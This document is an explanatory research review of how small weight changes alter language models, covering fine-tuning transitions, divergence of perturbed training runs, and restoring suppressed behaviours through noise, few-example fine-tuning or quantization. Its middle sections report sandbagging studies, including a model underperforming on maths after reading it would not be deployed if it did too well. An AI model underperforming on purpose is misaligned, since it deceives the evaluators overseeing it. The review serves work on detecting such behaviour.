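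Prakash and Dontabhaktuni measured Φ after every gradient step for SmolLM-360M. For "longing", Φ barely moved at first, then changed by 34 times the average in a single step. For "purpose", whose rival "meaning" is less similar, Φ rose gradually, and its largest single-step change was only 4.3 times the average.

They rule out a phase transition in the embeddings because the similarity between embeddings hardly changed during training. In Pythia-70M, sharp jumps also appeared with LoRA, which left the embeddings frozen. They attribute the jump to the softmax, because the logit gap for "longing" rose by only 0.009 in the step where Φ rose by 0.69.

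That explanation does not fit the reported numbers. With two competing words, changing the gap by 0.009 can move a probability by at most about 0.002. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni report that the probability of "longing" rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which requires its logit to rise by about 2.9 relative to the others. They computed the gap from embeddings rescaled to length 1, so the model's real logits probably moved much more. The reported value of Φ after the jump, 0.95, is also impossible under their formula, which gives 0.28 when all the probability is on "longing".

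Frozen embeddings also don't rule out a rapid change in the other layers. A simpler possibility is that a single training step was large enough to move the model through the whole transition. In the tests, "purpose" changed gradually at a learning rate of 0.00002 and jumped at 0.00003. LoRA, at the same learning rate as full fine-tuning, changed SmolLM's logit gap about 35 times more slowly, and the number of sentences with sharp jumps fell from nine to none. LLaMA-3.2-1B is an unexplained exception, with jumps on all ten sentences under both methods.

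Prakash and Dontabhaktuni warn against extending their figures to ordinary instruction tuning without new measurements, because they chose the ten sentences by hand. Testing models on the line between the weights before and after the jump would show how steep the change is. The same test would be useful for emergent misalignment, where a cut-off on a judge's ratings can make a steady decline look sudden.

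### When training continues after a small change

A small weight change affects the model once unless training continues, in which case it also alters the next gradient and, through it, later updates. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, two copies of a model that differ by q along a direction of curvature λ differ by (1 − ηλ)q after the next step. If ηλ is 0.01, the difference shrinks to 13% of its original size in 200 steps. If the loss curves downward along that direction and ηλ is −0.06, the difference grows about 115,000-fold in 200 steps.

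Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, measured this growth in a 77-million-weight language model. They copied the model partway through pre-training, changed one copy's weights by about one part in 100,000, and trained both copies on the same data in the same order. When they did this at step 2,000, the copies disagreed on 35.7% of top predictions after 200 more steps. Only one of 128 greedily generated texts was identical between the copies, although their validation losses stayed close.

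The result depended heavily on the checkpoint. The next table gives results after 1,000 further steps, including those for OLMo-1B, a larger open model.

| Difference between the copies | Small model from step 2,000 | Small model from step 4,000 | OLMo-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top predictions changed | about 27% | 1–1.5% | 2.3% |
| Generated texts identical | 0% | 75% | 63.6% |
| Benchmark answers changed | 13% | 1% | 0.5–1.3% |

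Liu and colleagues explain the steady loss partly by near-ties. If two tokens have probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, swapping those probabilities changes the top prediction but moves the loss by only 0.004. Greedy decoding magnifies the difference because every later token depends on the one that changed. Correct answers gained and lost can also cancel out. On PIQA, which has two possible answers per question, the copies disagreed on 28 of 200 questions but had the same accuracy. Each must therefore have been right on 14 questions that the other got wrong.

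Near-ties can't explain everything, though. At the sensitive checkpoint, the symmetric KL divergence between the copies reached 0.32 after 200 steps, so their probabilities also differed substantially, even though they predicted text about equally well.

Changing the optimizer's stored averages of past gradients had about as much effect as changing the weights. Two models with identical weights can therefore diverge if training resumes with slightly different optimizer states.

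These experiments don't show that fine-tuning is equally sensitive. Across ten checkpoints, how far the copies' later updates diverged correlated more strongly with the learning rate (0.98) than with Liu and colleagues' own sensitivity score (0.64). Fine-tuning usually uses a much lower learning rate than pre-training, so small differences may grow more slowly. Repeating the experiment on a fine-tuned model would show whether a change too small to affect its answers now could still affect them after the next round of training.

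## Can a small weight change bring back a behaviour that fine-tuning suppressed?

When fine-tuning stops a model from doing something, it may have erased the underlying ability, or it may have left it intact and only blocked its use. If the ability is only blocked, training on a few examples should bring the behaviour back, even on questions the examples don't cover. If the ability is gone, the model has to relearn it and should need about as many examples as a model that never had it.

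The size of the weight change that restores a behaviour is a less reliable guide to whether fine-tuning blocked the ability or erased it. If fine-tuning moved the weights by δ, a change of −δ restores the old model exactly in either case. The restoring change therefore never has to be larger than the fine-tuning change, though it is hard to find without the original weights. If the ability was only blocked, a smaller change may also work, because breaking any essential part of the block is enough.

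Random noise moves the weights too little along any one direction to undo the fine-tuning update. It could bring a behaviour back only if it disrupted the suppression more easily than the model's ability to produce the behaviour.

### Noise in models that underperform on purpose

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested this idea on eight open models. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, whether the model or its developer is responsible. They raised the noise from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, with five random seeds, and divided the best score by the score without noise.

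They used a prompt to make most of the models underperform. Two were password-locked, meaning fine-tuning had taught them to answer well only when the prompt contains a password. The password lets researchers check that the ability is still there. The table shows some of the results. AI2 contains school science questions, and WMDP tests hazardous knowledge.

| Model and test | Cause of underperformance | Best score with noise ÷ score without | Same ratio for the normal model |
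|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, AI2 | Prompt | 10.29 | 1.03 |
| Mistral-7B, WMDP | Prompt | 2.48 | 1.05 |
| Llama-3-8B, WMDP | Prompt | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| DeepSeek-7B, GSM8K | Password lock | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B, WMDP | Password lock | 3.12 | 1.01 |
| Mistral Large, GSM8K | Incentive in a file | 1.52 | 1.08 |

The prompted models have their ordinary weights, so noise only has to make them ignore an instruction. Those results say little about fine-tuning.

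A high ratio doesn't always mean that ability has returned. A model that deliberately picks wrong answers to four-option questions might score 5%. If noise makes it guess at random, it scores about 25%, which gives a ratio of 5. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 is possible only because its accuracy started below 10%. Guessing can't explain DeepSeek-7B's gain on GSM8K, where there are no options to choose from, but that ratio has a standard error of 1.67.

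The Mistral Large result is more natural, because nobody told the model to do badly. Its prompt included a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at maths, and it solved 66.6% of 30 problems. Two copies with noise added to their weights solved all 30, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the incentive. This supports the explanation that the noise disrupted the underperformance without damaging the model's maths ability.

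Full recovery is harder to establish because Tice and colleagues searched many noisy copies for the best score, and a copy with a true accuracy of 83% has about a 1 in 270 chance of solving all 30 problems. At the original accuracy of 66.6%, the chance is about 1 in 190,000, so the noise almost certainly helped.

### Later tests on fine-tuned models

Noise has done much worse in later tests on models trained to underperform. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team hide abilities in models and another try to find them. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B. Noise gave an average ratio of 1.094 on tasks where they underperformed and 1.038 on tasks where they did well. The same team had seen ratios of about 2 in prompted models.

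*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) tested eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Adding noise to the weights recovered between 0% and 3% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy, while fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103%. *Fuzzing LLMs Sometimes Makes Them Reveal Their Secrets* (Roger, 2025) added noise to the activations of a password-locked maths model, rather than to its weights. This gave no gain when the model always chose its most likely token. When the model sampled its tokens, the best of 100 noise vectors gave a small gain.

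Results for prompted models are mixed too. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, found that noise raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU score from 27% to 56% but slightly lowered GPT-OSS-20B's. They reported the average of five trials, a stricter test than the best of several hundred copies. But Taylor and colleagues also used the best score and still found little effect, so the type of lock must matter as well. Cedar was trained to copy a weaker model's token probabilities, which may leave less of a separate mechanism for noise to disrupt.

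The gains from RandOpt, the search over random perturbations, might also come from noise that releases suppressed ability, but Gan and Isola argue against this. Their method raised the OLMo-3-7B base model from 31.3% to 59.3% on MATH-500, and that model's public training data and code show no sign of deliberate suppression. They also point to gains in a model with only 0.5 billion weights, where strategic underperformance is unlikely, and to RandOpt's advantage over simple voting.

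The first argument is good evidence against deliberate suppression. It doesn't rule out an ability that the base model had but rarely used, for example because it answered in the wrong format. The third argument is weaker, since Dufour and colleagues found that simple voting does nearly as well on another version of OLMo.

### Why a few examples succeed where noise fails

Le and colleagues found that a password lock has a threshold. They compared a model's hidden states with and without the password and took the average difference as a direction. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the position along this direction was −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked. As they moved the hidden state from the locked position to the unlocked one, accuracy stayed at the locked level for most of the way, then rose steeply around 31, so a disturbance that covers half the distance restores almost no accuracy.

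Setting the position to its unlocked value in five chosen layers recovered 94% to 101% of the gap. This edits the activations rather than the weights, but it shows how little has to change. Two locked and two unlocked examples were enough to find a direction that recovered 97% of the gap.

A direction fitted to school science questions also restored hidden answers about hazardous biology. School science contains almost none of that knowledge, so the model must still have had it. But the directions for prompted and fine-tuned underperformance were nearly perpendicular, which could help explain why noise that works on one kind may not work on the other.

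Fine-tuning on a single example can bring back a suppressed ability. Taylor and colleagues trained each model repeatedly on one correct solution to a task, which fully restored Cedar's and Oak's performance on the tasks where they had underperformed. Training Cedar on a science solution also raised its score on a set of hacking challenges by 17 points. Oak underperformed only on the hacking challenges, and training it on other tasks did not help. Whether training on an unrelated task restores an ability seems to depend on whether a single mechanism suppresses performance on every task or each task has a separate one.

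Some blocks are much harder to remove. Circuit breaking trains a model to move its hidden states away from those that support a protected ability. When Le and colleagues added it to a password lock, neither fine-tuning nor their own method recovered more than 19% of the gap. The password still brought accuracy to within four points of the original model's, so the model had kept the ability.

Niyigaba and colleagues found a different pattern with two Mistral models, each in a password-locked and a circuit-broken version. In their own method, they look for attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) that become less correlated with related heads when the model underperforms, then train a small change to only those heads' outputs.

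| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| LoRA | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Selected heads only | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

Full fine-tuning did well on one of the circuit-broken models but badly on the password-locked ones, although Le and colleagues had used it to unlock such models almost completely. Its results on the locked base model also varied by 17 points between trials, so the training set-up probably matters a lot. Putting five examples in the prompt worked better on both password-locked models. The near-zero scores for noise are far below chance, which suggests that those models had stopped producing valid answers.

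### Knowledge that returns when the weights are rounded

Unlearning is fine-tuning that aims to remove particular knowledge, such as the contents of a book. Developers often save memory by rounding a model's weights to fewer bits, which is called quantization. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that this can undo the unlearning. After one unlearning method, a model retained 13% of its original knowledge of a set of books, but this rose to about 89% when its weights were rounded.

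The usual explanation is that unlearning changes each weight too little for the change to survive rounding. *QUAIL* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method that accounts for rounding, gives the argument. Rounding to N bits divides the range of the weights into 2ᴺ intervals and gives all weights in an interval the same value. If the weights run from −0.1 to 0.1, four bits give 16 intervals of width 0.0125. A change of 0.0001 then has a 0.8% chance of moving a weight into the next interval, so almost all the weights round to the same values as before unlearning.

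This explanation seems incomplete. A weight that crosses into the next interval jumps by 0.0125, 125 times the original change. Averaged over all the weights, the change is still 0.0001, so rounding concentrates the unlearning update in a few weights but doesn't cancel it. The rounding error itself may account for much of the suppressed behaviour's return. In this example, the error has a standard deviation of about 0.0036, slightly more than the noise at the edge of Qwen2.5-7B's basin. Adding random noise of the same size to an unlearned model would show whether rounding has any effect beyond that of noise.

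Newer unlearning methods can withstand rounding of the model's weights. *KUDA* (2026) describes a method that changes a model's internal representations of the unwanted knowledge. The forgetting largely survived rounding to 8 and 4 bits, on both a general unlearning benchmark and WMDP, though 4-bit rounding made the model somewhat less useful. The test involved no further training, so it doesn't show whether training on a few examples would bring the knowledge back.

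### Does preserved geometry mean an easy return?

In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated what fine-tuning changes inside a model when a behaviour becomes more or less common. They studied repetition, where a model gets stuck in a loop, and sycophancy, where it agrees with whatever the user believes. Their models included 23 from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families.

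They measured a behaviour's geometry in three steps:

1. Record the activity of units in the feed-forward layers on texts with and without the behaviour.
2. Train a simple classifier to tell the two apart using as few units as possible.
3. Find the few directions that capture most of the variation in those units when the behaviour occurs.

These directions span a small subspace. Wang and colleagues built one version of it from the units' raw activity and another from how much each unit contributes to its layer's output. A unit can be active often but contribute little, or the reverse.

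They compared subspaces before and after training by averaging the squared cosines of the angles between them. The average is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two planes that share a line and meet at 60 degrees score (1 + 0.25)/2, or 0.625.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the subspaces substantially, which Wang and colleagues call rewriting. Training on a reward mostly preserved them but changed how the model used them, which they call reweighting. For example, the model might enter the states linked to sycophancy less often, or those states might affect its answers less. Part of the difference could come from how far each kind of training moves the model, and comparing the two at equal KL divergence would help check this.

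If the geometry is intact, a behaviour could in principle return through a very small change. In a simplified version of their model, the probability of the behaviour is 1/(1 + e^−(z+τ)), where z is the position in the subspace and τ is a threshold term. With z = 3 and τ = −7, the probability is 1.8%. Raising τ to −1 increases the probability to 88% without moving the subspace.

But a suppressed behaviour can be hard to restore even when the geometry is intact. In their circuit-broken model, Le and colleagues found a mapping that closely reproduced the unlocked hidden states, including their position along the gate direction. The mapping recovered none of the ability, apparently because later layers diverted the hidden states again.

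A suppressed behaviour can be easy to restore even if fine-tuning has changed the geometry of its representation. Password locks, which hide a behaviour unless the prompt contains a password, are usually created by supervised fine-tuning, yet training on one example can restore the behaviour without the password. Wang and colleagues' measure describes how a behaviour is represented, but only retraining can show how many examples it takes to restore it.

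### Restoring a behaviour and creating one

Restoring a blocked behaviour takes less information than creating a new one, because the training data only has to get the model to use abilities it already has. This is why training on one science solution could improve Cedar's hacking. New facts, by contrast, must be in the training data. When Gröger and colleagues taught models an arbitrary lookup table, eight examples barely helped with entries they didn't include.

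A quick gain doesn't prove that an ability was hidden. Training on one example raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by 35 points, although the password raised it by only 13. Taylor and colleagues also saw gains of ten points in models that nobody had trained to underperform. A slow return doesn't prove that the ability was erased either, since circuit breaking can make an intact ability very hard to recover.

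A fairer test would be to train a suppressed model and a model that never learned the material on the same few examples, then ask both about facts the examples leave out. If only the suppressed model improves, its weights must still have held those facts.
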